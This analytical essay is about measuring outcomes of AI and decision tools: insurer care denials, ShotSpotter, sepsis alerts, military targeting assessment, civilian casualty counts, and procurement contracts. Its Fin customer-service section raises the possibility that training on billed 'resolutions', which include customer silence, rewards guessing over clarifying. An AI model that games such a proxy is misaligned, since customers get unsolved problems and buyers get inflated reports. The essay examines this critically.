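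In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith proceed (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge granted the families' request for documents, in whole or in part, in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The court then gave the families until September 14 to name experts for their bid to make the case a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August the two sides were still arguing over whether the insurer could add a new defense (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

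No court appears to have ruled on whether the software wrongly cut anyone's care. A ruling might not establish what happened to patients, because the surviving claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept its promises to members. Researchers would need to link patients' predicted and actual days of care to later falls, readmissions and deaths, then compare those outcomes with the outcomes of similar patients whose caregivers had no such target.

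### Faster alerts and unsolved shootings

ShotSpotter uses microphones around a city to detect and locate gunfire. Its maker, SoundThinking, advertises alerts in under 60 seconds and says police learn of more than 90% of gunfire with the system, compared with 12% without it. In its standard contracts, the company has typically promised to detect and locate 90% of outdoor gunfire in the covered area. Both requirements concern the alert, so the company can meet them whatever the police find when they arrive.

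If someone is shot and nobody calls 911, an alert may be the victim's only chance of quick help, which is a good reason to pay for speed. But such cases were rare in Durham, North Carolina. Duke University's Wilson Center, in *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*, found 52 serious incidents in the pilot area. ShotSpotter sent an alert for 26 of them, and someone called 911 for 50, so police could have learned of at most two through ShotSpotter alone. The system more than doubled the number of gunshot notifications, and the median response time fell by 1.2 minutes.

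The low detection rate for serious incidents shows that a detection rate for all gunfire can be a poor guide to the cases a city cares about most. Such a rate gives fifty shots fired into the air on an empty lot 50 times the weight of a shooting with a victim. The low rate for serious incidents doesn't prove that the company broke its promise, since some of the shots may have been indoors.

Comparing areas with and without ShotSpotter gives stronger evidence. *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City*, published in the Michigan Chronicle, reports that police recovered more guns in the areas with ShotSpotter and, in Kansas City, also collected more ballistic evidence. They didn't solve a larger share of shootings in either city, and the number of people shot didn't fall. Pittsburgh's controller found that police responded faster, but arrests didn't surge and gun incidents didn't drop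 significantly (Burdelski, 2025, *ShotSpotter hastens police response but has little impact on arrests, audit finds*).

Some results are positive. *Shootings, seizures, and speed*, a study of a mid-sized capital city, found that non-fatal shootings fell in the covered zones relative to comparison areas and police seized more guns, but fatal shootings didn't change. In a 2026 evaluation in St. Louis, Southern Illinois University Edwardsville (SIUE) found few false alerts and credited the system with reporting about 75% of the gunfire that police learned of in the expansion zone.

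A failure to find fewer shootings is also weaker evidence than it sounds. In an area with 100 shootings a year, the total will often rise or fall by ten by chance, so a real drop of 10% would be easy to miss, and most covered areas are small. The Manhattan Institute's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* concludes that many studies "are unable to measure" a gain in solved cases or a fall in shootings.

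Chicago shut the system down in September 2024, which allowed another comparison. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After ShotSpotter* reports that response times to top-priority calls fell by 4.2 minutes in the police beats that had used ShotSpotter, about twice the drop elsewhere. The project suggests that officers who used to chase alerts could now answer emergency calls. If so, a contract that measures only the response to alerts would miss the delays for everyone else who calls the police.

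The company objects in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that this is a descriptive before-and-after comparison, not a rigorous study of causes. The objection is fair. Response times improved in both groups, so something else was changing in the city, and beats with ShotSpotter may already have had slower responses and more room to improve. If we make the generous assumption that those beats would otherwise have improved as much as the rest, the shutdown accounts for about two of the 4.2 minutes.

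SoundThinking also says that the analysis doesn't measure the system's core purpose of detecting unreported gunfire and getting help there faster. ShotSpotter serves that purpose fairly well. The dispute is largely about whether a city is buying faster arrivals or fewer people shot, and even a careful study may not show whether one leads to the other. In Fayetteville, North Carolina, officers arrived sooner after alerts, but the Wilson Center had no data to show whether this helped victims or investigations.

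### When silence counts as a solution

Intercom, a customer-service software company that renamed itself Fin in May 2026, sells an AI agent also called Fin. The company charges $0.99 for each "outcome", which is usually a resolved conversation. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves after an answer without asking for more help. The company assumes a resolution after 24 hours of silence and bills for it, but cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help.

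The company's pricing page confirms that the company bills for a resolution when a frustrated customer leaves, unless the software detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. In *AI Resolution Rate*, the company criticizes a rival measure, containment, for counting a customer who gets a vague answer and leaves as a success.

Suppose 1,000 customers write in. Of these, 200 confirm that Fin helped, 500 go silent after an answer and 300 ask for a person. The buyer pays $693 for 700 resolutions, whether or not the silent customers' problems were solved. If a fifth of the silent customers still had their problem, Fin solved 600 problems at $1.16 each. If half of them did, it solved 450 at $1.54 each.

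Buyers aren't charged if Fin asks the customer to clarify something and gets no reply. This protects them from paying for abandoned conversations, but it also means that a guess earns more than a sensible question when the customer doesn't reply, because the guess is still billed at $0.99.

Whether this has affected the model is unknown. *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6*, in VentureBeat, reports that the company trained Apex 1.0 by reinforcement learning on "real resolution outcomes". If those outcomes included silence, the training objective included the unit the company bills for. VentureBeat doesn't report whether they did, and notes that the training also covered recognizing when a customer is still frustrated. For the newer Apex 2.0, Fin reports 8.6% more *confirmed* resolutions, a better measure because silence doesn't count toward it.

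Buyers' own checks gave conflicting results. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a 2025 post on the company's forum, bosbeest reviewed 40 conversations. Fin had marked 16 as resolved, but bosbeest judged that it hadn't solved nine of them. That leaves seven, or 17.5%, where the dashboard showed 40%. (The post gives 12.5%, which seems to be a slip.) In a 2026 thread, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (started by evidueMaker), a user with about 2,000 conversations a month reported finding only a handful wrongly marked as resolved, mostly because customers had ignored good advice. Both are anecdotes, and people with a grievance are more likely to post.

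The question in the thread was how often customers whose conversations Fin had marked resolved came back by email or phone. None of the replies gave a rate. The company seems to have improved what buyers can see within its own software, though. In Osmundsen (2026), *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, one of its customers asked in May 2026 for a count of people who open a *new* conversation soon after a resolution, and the company marked the request as released the following month.

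A low rate of customers returning to a chatbot could be a bad sign, because those who don't return may have given up on the chatbot or the company rather than solved their problem. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 customers, only 27% were willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

Satisfaction ratings measure customers' opinions directly, but few customers give them. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) studied 70,450 support conversations that a fundraising platform had handled through Intercom and Fin. Customers rated only 5.55% of the conversations. About 9% of those ratings were low, but the share of all customers who were unhappy depends almost entirely on the people who gave no rating. If 20% of those people were unhappy, the overall share would be about 19%.

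Potteiger, who works for a company that sells this kind of analysis, had a language model estimate customer satisfaction from conversation text. When the model flagged a customer as unhappy, it was right about half the time, but it found only 31% of the low ratings. The results don't separate conversations handled by AI from those handled by people. Still, some customers thanked the agent and then gave the lowest rating, so silence or politeness is not reliable evidence of success.

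The vendor can also redefine the resolution rate, which is a problem for buyers who track it over time. In mid-2026 the company stopped counting conversations in which Fin never had a chance to answer. Sher gives an example in *Update to Fin performance metrics* in which the rate rises from 33% to 50% with the same 250 resolutions. The new definition is arguably better for judging the software's answers, and bills didn't change, but a manager who compared June with August could easily have credited the software with a large improvement.

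The Brazilian bank Nubank tested its AI support agents more carefully. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes live A/B tests, in which different customers get different versions. The tests measured both the share of problems handled without a person and a satisfaction score based on whether customers would recommend the service. The paper notes that a team can usually raise satisfaction by passing hard cases to people, but that this lowers the share handled without a person. For questions about card delivery, the new version raised that share by 29 percentage points and satisfaction by 37.

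That is much better evidence than either figure alone. However, it compares the new agent only with earlier ones, and human staff still had a satisfaction score ten points higher. The bank's own employees did the study, and they asked customers right after the conversation, before someone who had been promised a new card could know whether it would arrive.

### A sepsis alert and fewer deaths

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment improves the odds of survival. The TREWS software scans patients' records for signs of sepsis and prompts a clinician to confirm or dismiss each alert. In a *Nature Medicine* study, Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) followed its use in five American hospitals. Of the 590,736 patients monitored, they analyzed 6,877 with sepsis whom the software had flagged before they received antibiotics.

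When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, patients were less likely to die in the hospital. After adjustment for how sick they were, the difference was 3.3 percentage points (plausible range 1.7 to 5.1), or about one fewer death for every 30 patients. In the hospitals' existing records, this measure of speed was associated with the outcome everyone wanted.

Every patient in the main analysis had an alert, and the study compared them by how quickly someone responded. It didn't compare hospitals with and without the software. Wards that confirm alerts promptly may have more nurses or better doctors, so their patients might have done better anyway. Some of the researchers also stood to earn money from the system. The link between prompt confirmation and better outcomes comes from clinicians who had little reason to confirm an alert unless they believed it. If a hospital made confirmation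 within three hours a staff target, people could meet it by clicking "confirm" before seeing the patient, and the benefit might disappear.

A randomized trial provides firmer evidence for sepsis alerts in general. Arabi and colleagues (2024), in *JAMA*, turned on an electronic alert in 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia in random order, using the wards still waiting for it as the comparison. Among about 60,000 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in the hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert. The alert used a simple rule based on a few vital signs, not machine learning, so the trial is stronger evidence for prompting staff to look for sepsis than for any particular model.

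The quality of the model still matters. Wong and colleagues (2021, *JAMA Internal Medicine*) tested a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals had adopted from Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software. The model raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. Epic has since revised it.

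## Which outcomes can be collected?

A hospital usually has a record of whether a sepsis patient survived, because it was treating the patient. Armed forces rarely have such records for the people and places they attack. They may see a hole in a building's roof within minutes, but can wait years to learn whether the attack helped to end the war.

The table compares seven outcomes a military buyer might want to know. The last column concerns the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the action or without the software. The costs are rough and relative to each other.

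| Outcome | Who can observe it | Delay | Cost | Main error | Is there a counterfactual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | Aircrews, drones, satellites | Minutes to hours | Low | Decoys, and damage that doesn't show from above | Obvious for the strike, not for the software |
| Loss of enemy capability | Intelligence analysts, sometimes inspectors | A day or two for one target, weeks or longer for a whole system | High | Repairs, spares and hidden stocks | Rarely |
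| Enemy activity | Troops and sensors | Days to months | Low, because units already report it | Counts rise when forces look harder | Sometimes, by comparing areas |
| Civilian harm | Residents, hospitals, outside investigators, the military | Days for a first report, over a year for some official findings | Moderate | Missed deaths, and disputes over who was a civilian | Sometimes, by comparing many similar strikes |
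| Local opinion | Survey teams | Weeks to months | Moderate, high in a war zone | Fear, and missing people who fled | Sometimes, by comparing areas |
| Decision quality | Experts who review the file | Days to weeks | Moderate | Reviewers trust the same bad data | Yes, by giving staff the same case with and without the software |
| Political aim | Leaders, diplomats, later historians | Months to decades | Small for an estimate, but no spending makes it certain | Optimism, and too many possible causes | Almost never |

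A buyer has to decide whether to measure what the strike changed or what the software changed. A photograph of a collapsed bridge is enough to show what the strike changed, because the bridge would not have collapsed without a bomb. It doesn't show what the software changed, because a staff without it might have bombed the same bridge an hour later. Decision quality is the one row where a buyer can easily compare staffs with and without the software, but it measures performance rather than outcomes, since a sound decision can still turn out badly.

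### Rules for choosing an indicator

The ALSSA manual on operation assessment requires an indicator to be relevant to an important question, observable or collectable at a reasonable cost, responsive enough to change in time to affect decisions, and resourced, with people and equipment assigned to collect it. (Another list in the manual has "measurable" instead of "collectable".) The political aim is the most relevant outcome in the table, but it responds far too slowly to guide next week's operations. Physical damage is less relevant but does well on every other criterion.

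The manual also calls for staff to define each indicator precisely enough that different observers in different places would record the same thing. It treats a number as questionable if an assessor can't tell the commander what unit it is in, and it rejects indexes that weight ranked scores and combine them. The Vietnam hamlet grades would probably have failed both tests.

Resources may be the hardest requirement to meet. ALSSA acknowledges that collecting information about results competes with other demands for the same sensors. A drone filming a past target isn't looking for new ones, so a headquarters judged on nominations lowers its score slightly each time it checks a result. The manual tells staff to inform the commander of anything they won't collect and to present it as an added risk, which at least makes the gap visible.

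Staff should also record a baseline before the operation starts. In ALSSA's example, a unit has to secure a border after two years of attacks by proxy forces, and those attacks are the baseline. Before installing software, a buyer could likewise record how often nominations turned out to be wrong and how many strikes harmed civilians.

The baseline period needs to be long enough to show what a typical month looks like. Organizations often buy a new tool after things have gone badly, and bad months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. If a unit averages 20 attacks a month and gets its software after a month with 28, the next month will probably have fewer attacks even if the software does nothing.

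### Damage, from a crater to a weapons program

Battle damage assessment usually has three phases. Masterson's *Using Assessment to Achieve Predictive Battlespace Awareness* gives typical times for each. Physical assessment, which covers what the weapon hit and broke, takes minutes to hours. Functional assessment covers whether the target can still do its job, and has historically taken 24 to 48 hours. Target system assessment covers the larger system the target belongs to, and may take days to weeks.

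For an airfield, the first phase identifies craters in the runway, and the second determines whether aircraft can still take off. The third estimates whether the enemy air force can still fight over the capital, since preventing that was the actual objective in ALSSA's air-superiority plan. The enemy can fill craters overnight or move its aircraft, so the third assessment can be wrong even when the first is correct.

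General Schwarzkopf wanted air strikes to disable at least half of Iraq's armor before the ground attack in 1991. Masterson compares what American agencies believed on February 23 with an expert estimate made after the war.

| Share no longer able to fight | Tanks | Armored personnel carriers | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff and CENTCOM | 39% | 32% | 47% |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 16% | 13% | 20% |
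| CIA | 12% | 9% | 8% |
| Postwar estimate | 48% | 30% | 60% |

The air campaign had almost reached its goal for tanks according to the postwar figure, but was only about a quarter of the way there according to the CIA's. Schwarzkopf attacked the next day anyway. Nearly all of these estimates were too low, unlike the body counts in Vietnam. A tank that has burned out inside can look intact from above, so analysts who insist on visible proof tend to undercount.

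A strike can also succeed without causing damage. Masterson describes a ground commander in the same war who called for help against a larger Iraqi force. The only aircraft available in time were B-52s with unsuitable bombs. Later images showed craters all over the desert and no destroyed vehicles, but the Iraqis had retreated without engaging the American troops. The damage report was "no apparent damage", but the ground commander called the mission a success. The Iraqis might have turned back for some other reason, but a system trained on damage reports would have learned that the strike was a failure.

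The American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on June 22, 2025 are a more recent case. Within hours, President Trump announced that Iran's main enrichment sites had been obliterated. On June 24, CNN and The New York Times reported that a preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the setback at only a few months. On June 25, the CIA's director said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. On July 2, a Pentagon spokesman put the delay at one to two years, probably closer to two. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

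Some of these estimates are compatible, because restarting a few centrifuges takes much less time than rebuilding a plant. Analysts wrote the early assessment at about the point when a functional assessment is normally due, and they said they had low confidence in it. Satellite photos showed holes in the mountain above Fordow, but not the centrifuges underneath. They also couldn't show what had happened to about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, which Iran might have moved beforehand. In November 2025 inspectors still hadn't been able to verify that stock.

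More time would have helped answer those questions, but it would not have helped establish when Iran would otherwise have reached some point, which is the date a two-year delay is measured from. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, so nobody knew when, or whether, it would have finished one.

The president had also announced the result before the analysts had one. ALSSA warns that public use of assessments creates pressure to present the results in a particular way. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth dismissed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials cited only a loss of confidence, so it is unclear whether the leaked assessment was the reason, but other analysts could easily have concluded that it was.

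### Enemy activity and local opinion

Records of enemy activity are easy to collect because units write them anyway. In Iraq and Afghanistan, soldiers filled in a standard form for each significant event, with separate fields for the details. ALSSA notes that analysts could later use these forms to answer questions nobody had planned to ask, such as which kinds of attack caused the most casualties. Adding a field for whether software had flagged the target beforehand would take little work.

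The main weakness of counting enemy contacts is that a unit that patrols more will meet and report more enemies. Looking at several indicators together helps. A fall in tips from residents is ambiguous by itself, but if enemy contacts are also falling, ALSSA takes it as a likely sign that fewer enemies are left to report. If enemy attacks fall while friendly casualties rise, the attacks may be getting more effective, but a dashboard that shows only the number of attacks would make this look like progress.

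Measuring local opinion requires surveys or focus groups. People may give whatever answer seems safest when armed men are nearby, and survey teams can't interview those who have died or fled. As with the population figures in Vietnam, flight can make the situation look better, because average opinion of the troops improves when the angriest residents leave.

### Four counts of the dead in Yemen

From March 15 to May 6, 2025, the United States bombed the Houthis, the rebel movement that controls much of Yemen, in Operation Rough Rider. Associated Press' *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year* (2026) gives the Pentagon's count of civilian casualties. The Yemeni rights group Mwatana published its own count in Costs of War's *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026). Middle East Eye (2025) reports a third count, by Airwars,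 and the Yemen Data Project has a fourth.

| Who counted | Civilians killed | Civilians injured |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 153 | 243 |
| Mwatana | 208 | 341 |
| Airwars | at least 224 | not given |
| Yemen Data Project | at least 238 | at least 467 |

The Pentagon's figures come from only three strikes. One of them, on the Ras Isa oil port, killed 80 people and injured 171. CENTCOM judged from intelligence, imagery and public reporting that the three strikes "more likely than not" harmed civilians. Mwatana visited several sites and interviewed 59 survivors, relatives, witnesses and others. Militaries seldom talk to victims' families, though they can match reports to their own flight records. An outside group can learn a victim's name but may not know whether that person was a fighter.

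The totals differ by a factor of about 1.6, but the share of strikes that harmed civilians differs much more. The Yemen Data Project counted 339 American strikes, so the Pentagon's three harmful strikes are less than 1%. Mwatana counted 46 harmful incidents, including some from an earlier campaign that caused 27 casualties. If each incident harmed at least one person, at most 27 came from that campaign and at least 19 from Rough Rider, which is more than 5% of the strikes. An indicator based on harmful strikes would therefore depend heavily on who counted them.

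Counts also depend on rules about what to include. According to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), the Pentagon's count of civilian deaths for 2025 leaves out anyone killed in its airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) finds that the military has not accounted for dozens of that year's victims.

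Militaries and outside groups also disagree about who carried out an attack. This can be hard to tell in Yemen, which has had a civil war and where both the US military and the CIA have run strikes. Airwars' *Eroding Transparency* (2020) estimated that American actions in Yemen under President Trump killed 86 or more civilians, while Al-Monitor (2020) reports that CENTCOM acknowledged no more than 12. At least 63 of the 86 died in actions that the military had officially confirmed as its own, so uncertainty about who attacked can account for at most 23 of the 74 deaths that CENTCOM did not acknowledge. Airwars blamed the poor tracking partly on the lack of a permanent casualty team for Yemen.

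Official counts are also slow. Airwars had its count for Rough Rider in 2025, but the Pentagon's did not become public until August 2026, 15 months after the campaign ended.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm offices

The Pentagon did build an organization for this work, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, in 2023. It followed a 2022 strategy that, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), called for mapping where civilians were in real time and analyzing the risks before an attack.

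In January 2025 the center had 40 staff and expected to be fully operational by the end of the year, but it finished the year with nine. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) cites an unreleased Pentagon report showing that the center also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the strike on the school in Minab.

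The center was also developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments, which could help nine people do work meant for 40. However, speed will again be the easiest thing to measure. Losing the database makes it harder to check whether the assistant reaches the same conclusions as trained investigators, and removes a baseline for judging other software.

Rose and Allam (2026), in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, report that Hegseth polled top commanders in 2025 and that all of them wanted to keep the civilian protection program intact. Lawmakers later warned that the cuts might break the law (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*). By August 2026 the department was considering a partial restoration. But the United States sent no delegation in September when a multinational group on protecting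 civilians, which it had co-founded, met at NATO headquarters (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

### Results that never appear

Even a well-staffed office would mostly see the results of strikes that went ahead. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem. In bail decisions, one of their examples, a court can learn whether a released defendant commits a crime, but not whether a jailed defendant would have committed one.

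In a hypothetical example, a commander approves 400 of 1,000 nominations, and later checks show that 360 of the 400 were valid targets. Here are two possible situations.

| | Few valid targets rejected | Many valid targets rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, valid | 360 | 360 |
| Approved, not valid | 40 | 40 |
| Rejected, valid | 60 | 300 |
| Rejected, not valid | 540 | 300 |
| Share of all valid targets approved | 86% | 55% |

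The army sees only the first two rows, which are identical. It knows that 90% of approved targets were valid, but it can't tell whether the commander missed 60 valid targets or 300. A model trained on these results has the same gap in its data. If the army then uses the model to choose which targets the commander sees, the next year's records will cover an even narrower range of targets.

Selective labels also hide the benefits of caution. If a planner cancels a strike because software warned of civilians, there is no explosion to investigate and usually no record of whether anyone was there. Headquarters can easily count cancelled strikes, but not the civilians who may have been spared.

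### How many strikes would it take?

Serious harm is hopefully rare, which makes it hard to measure. Suppose 2% of strikes harm civilians and a new tool cuts this to 1%. A buyer wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power), and only a 5% chance of finding a difference if none exists. The number of strikes needed in each group, with and without the tool, is roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

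where $p_1=0.02$ and $p_2=0.01$ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen 5% and 80%. The answer is about 2,300 strikes in each group. The whole comparison would rest on about 46 harmful strikes in one group and 23 in the other.

The 2026 campaign in Iran was large enough for this comparison. At about 340 targets a day, American forces would have struck 4,600 targets in two weeks. The 339 strikes in Yemen were far too few. If half of them had used such a tool, the comparison would have failed to detect the tool's benefit about nine times in ten. Airwars' Somalia comparison had even fewer strikes.

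Poor records further increase the number of strikes needed. If investigators find only half of the harmful strikes, the measured rates fall to 1% and 0.5%, and each group needs about 4,700 strikes. Counting deaths instead wouldn't solve the problem, because one strike can dominate the total, as the Ras Isa strike did in Yemen.

### Partial remedies

A random audit of rejected cases is the most direct remedy for selective labels. A bank can lend to a few applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay. An army can't bomb targets it has rejected, but it can watch some of them for longer. If analysts investigate 100 of the 600 rejected nominations, chosen at random, and find that ten were valid, the best estimate for all 600 is 60, with a plausible range of about 33 to 105, which is enough to rule out 300. This estimate assumes that the analysts can tell whether a target was valid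 and that the targets haven't changed since they were rejected. Even then, the audit shows only whether a target was valid, not what attacking it would have achieved.

Differences between decision-makers can provide similar evidence without extra surveillance. Suppose nominations are assigned to two officers roughly at random. For every 100 nominations each receives, one officer approves 60, of which 48 are valid, and the other approves 40, of which 36 are valid. The additional 20 approvals contain 12 valid targets, so the stricter officer is probably rejecting many valid ones. This inference holds only if the officers get similar cases and the lenient one approves nearly everything the strict one would.

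A staggered rollout, as in the Saudi trial of sepsis alerts, would address the counterfactual by giving headquarters the software in random order. The Pentagon has been extending Maven to all its commands, which leaves few places without it for comparison, but it could still stagger updates. Some of the changes that engineers made after the Minab strike could have reached different headquarters in random order. Withholding a safety feature would be hard to justify, but if engineers can't install it everywhere at once, choosing the order at random has little downside.

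The design assumes that headquarters don't affect each other, which fails if they share target lists. They also need to have the same rules for strikes, or at least rules that change at the same time. And strikes planned by the same staff tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information. If $m$ is the number of strikes per headquarters and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results, the required number of strikes grows by a factor of

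$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With 100 strikes per headquarters, even a correlation of 0.01 roughly doubles the requirement. A smaller war may not have enough headquarters for this. A natural experiment can sometimes replace a planned rollout, as the rounding cutoffs did for Dell and Querubin, but a buyer can't count on finding one.

Any of these comparisons requires a log of what the software recommended, what the person did and why. Such information can be classified, as Shabibi found with Maven. A log of overrides also gives lopsided evidence. If the software ranks a building low and the commander attacks it anyway, there is a result to record. If the software recommends the building and the commander refuses, there usually isn't, so the random audit is needed as well. The log is also unreliable if people don't record their real reasons, which they may not do if managers treat overrides as resistance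 to the tool.

Expert review can fill some of the gaps. Reviewers get the file as it stood before the decision, without learning how the strike turned out or whether a person or the software proposed it. Not knowing the outcome prevents them from calling a decision bad just because it ended badly. But they also need access to information outside the file. American databases listed the school in Minab as a military site, so reviewers who saw only those records might have approved the strike too.

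Surrogate outcomes are easier to measure because they happen sooner or more often. One possible surrogate is the share of strikes for which nobody had checked recent images. If a tool cuts this share from 20% to 10%, about 200 strikes in each group are enough to detect the change. The buyer then has to assume that fewer missed checks lead to less harm. A similar assumption failed in an American heart trial published in 1991. Doctors had expected drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats to save lives, but 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Giving staff a target for missed checks could also lead them to click "checked" without looking at the images, as with sepsis alerts.

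### What is within reach

Armed forces can already record visible damage, enemy attacks on their own forces, and first reports of civilian harm. They can also log what software recommended and what people did with it, since the software already handles most of that information. None of this requires new science, but commanders would have to give up a little surveillance time for some of it.

Collecting data on functional damage, confirmed civilian harm, local opinion, decision quality and the fate of rejected nominations requires investment, some of it fairly modest. Mwatana documented two campaigns in Yemen with site visits and 59 interviews, while Costs of War estimates that the United States spent at least $2.76 billion over two years on operations in Yemen, Iran and the wider region. Access matters as much as money. An army that controls a district can survey its residents every month,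 as the Americans did with hamlets in Vietnam, but American survey teams could not have worked freely in Iran during the war, whatever their budget.

The political aim remains a matter of judgment, and so does much of target system assessment. In War on the Rocks' *Measuring War*, Brad DeWees, an Air Force major, argues that what ultimately matters is whether an adversary becomes less willing to rely on force. People can only estimate this. DeWees wants the military to record such an estimate for each action and train AI on the results. If the assessors were too optimistic, the model's predictions would be too. To guard against this, DeWees suggests that the people who assess missions have different bosses from those who carry them out, and that several independent assessments be averaged.

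Independence is the difficult part. If $k$ assessors each make errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

If assessors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five assessments reduces the variance by 40%, and averaging even 1,000 reduces it by less than half. The errors of officers who went to the same schools and read the same intelligence could easily be that correlated, and averaging doesn't remove optimism they all share.

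## How could a buyer set indicators that hold up?

A buyer who can't yet measure the outcome has to judge a tool by the figures available, which will mostly measure speed and volume. Andrew Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel, recommended in *High Output Management* (1983) that managers pair each such figure with another that measures the damage that pursuing the first might cause. For example, a manager who tries to keep stocks low should also track how often the company runs out of parts.

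### A limit that speed can't buy off

Pairing two measures helps only if a good score on one can't make up for a bad score on the other. Suppose tool A nominates 100 targets a day and gets two wrong, while tool B nominates 200 and gets ten wrong. A buyer who gives one point per nomination and takes off five for each mistake scores A at 90 and B at 150, so B wins despite making five times as many mistakes. A buyer who rejects any tool with more than 3% wrong nominations would reject B, which is at 5%, however fast it is.

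However, adding easy targets can lower an error rate. If B added 200 unmistakable truck parks a day, its error rate would fall to 2.5%, but it would still make the same number of mistakes. The buyer therefore needs a separate limit for each kind of target.

The multitask model shows why checking needs its own measure, though there is less evidence from practice. Nubank judged its support agents on both automation and customer satisfaction, but no one seems to have compared paired indicators with single ones in a military headquarters.

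A good tool will also sometimes fail a strict limit by chance. Suppose the limit is a 3% error rate and assessors audit 100 nominations. A tool with a true error rate of 2% will fail about 14% of the time, and one with a true rate of 6% will pass about as often. With 400 nominations, the good tool fails about 6% of the time and the bad one passes less than 1% of the time. A buyer who wants a strict limit has to pay for an audit large enough to enforce it reliably.

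### Assessors with nothing to sell

Vendors often don't supply error figures. Of the 39 vendor forms that Kuehnert and colleagues reviewed, 21 contained no performance results, although 18 of those 21 mentioned a metric. One vendor, asked about performance, reported a 70 to 90% cut in report-writing time, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether the reports are right.

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026), a guide to buying AI for the justice system, recommends independent validation of performance claims for systems that carry substantial risk. It also recommends contracts that set success criteria for pilots and give outside experts the right to audit. Epic's sepsis model shows why these checks are worthwhile, since outside researchers reported its faults only after many hospitals had adopted it.

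The office that runs a system, like the Pentagon's AI office, also has a stake in the result. Having an outsider do the calculation doesn't solve this if the office still chooses the question. *An Enterprise Cost-Effectiveness Approach to Decisionmaking* (Mouton, Bartels and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise that RAND researchers held with former defense officials. The exercise suggested that people with a stake in a result could set the scope of an analysis to get the answer they wanted. Assessors therefore need to choose the sample and have their own access to the records.

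Independent assessors will tend toward their own bias, delay, if they are blamed for approving a bad tool but not for holding up a good one. A deadline would help. If the assessors miss it, the tool could stay in limited use until they finish, so that neither side gains by stalling. Assessors also cost money and need security clearances, and the Pentagon has halved its independent test office instead of expanding it.

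### What to write into the contract

A military buyer could copy contract terms that US civilian agencies already have. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), memorandum M-25-22 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires contracts to let an agency monitor a system regularly, for example every quarter. When the agency tests independently, it must use its own data, which should resemble the data in real use and stay hidden from the vendor. OMB also encourages agencies to require vendors to restore an earlier version if a new one falls short and, where practicable, to set criteria for ending a system's use.

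The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, which would normally exclude a targeting tool. Military program offices can still use the same terms on their own initiative. The Pentagon issued its own guidance on AI purchases in October 2026. According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, the guidance is meant to support President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

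*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the person who uses the software. Its sample clause for a case-handling system requires that staff can override every AI recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. An override button can still be useless if the screen is confusing or the user has only ten seconds to decide. The paper also recommends that buyers control model updates and test the system before acceptance with typical users working through realistic scenarios.

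For a targeting tool, the log should also include the model version, the candidates that nobody approved, and the unrounded score. Dell and Querubin had to reconstruct the unrounded scores for Vietnam's hamlets.

The engineering association IEEE has a standard that covers the whole purchase, IEEE 3119-2025 (IEEE, 2025). IEEE Standards Association's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement* lists the standard's six processes: problem definition, solicitation preparation, vendor evaluation, solution evaluation, contract negotiation and contract monitoring. Defining the problem first lets a buyer state the desired result before a vendor's demonstration suggests an easier one.

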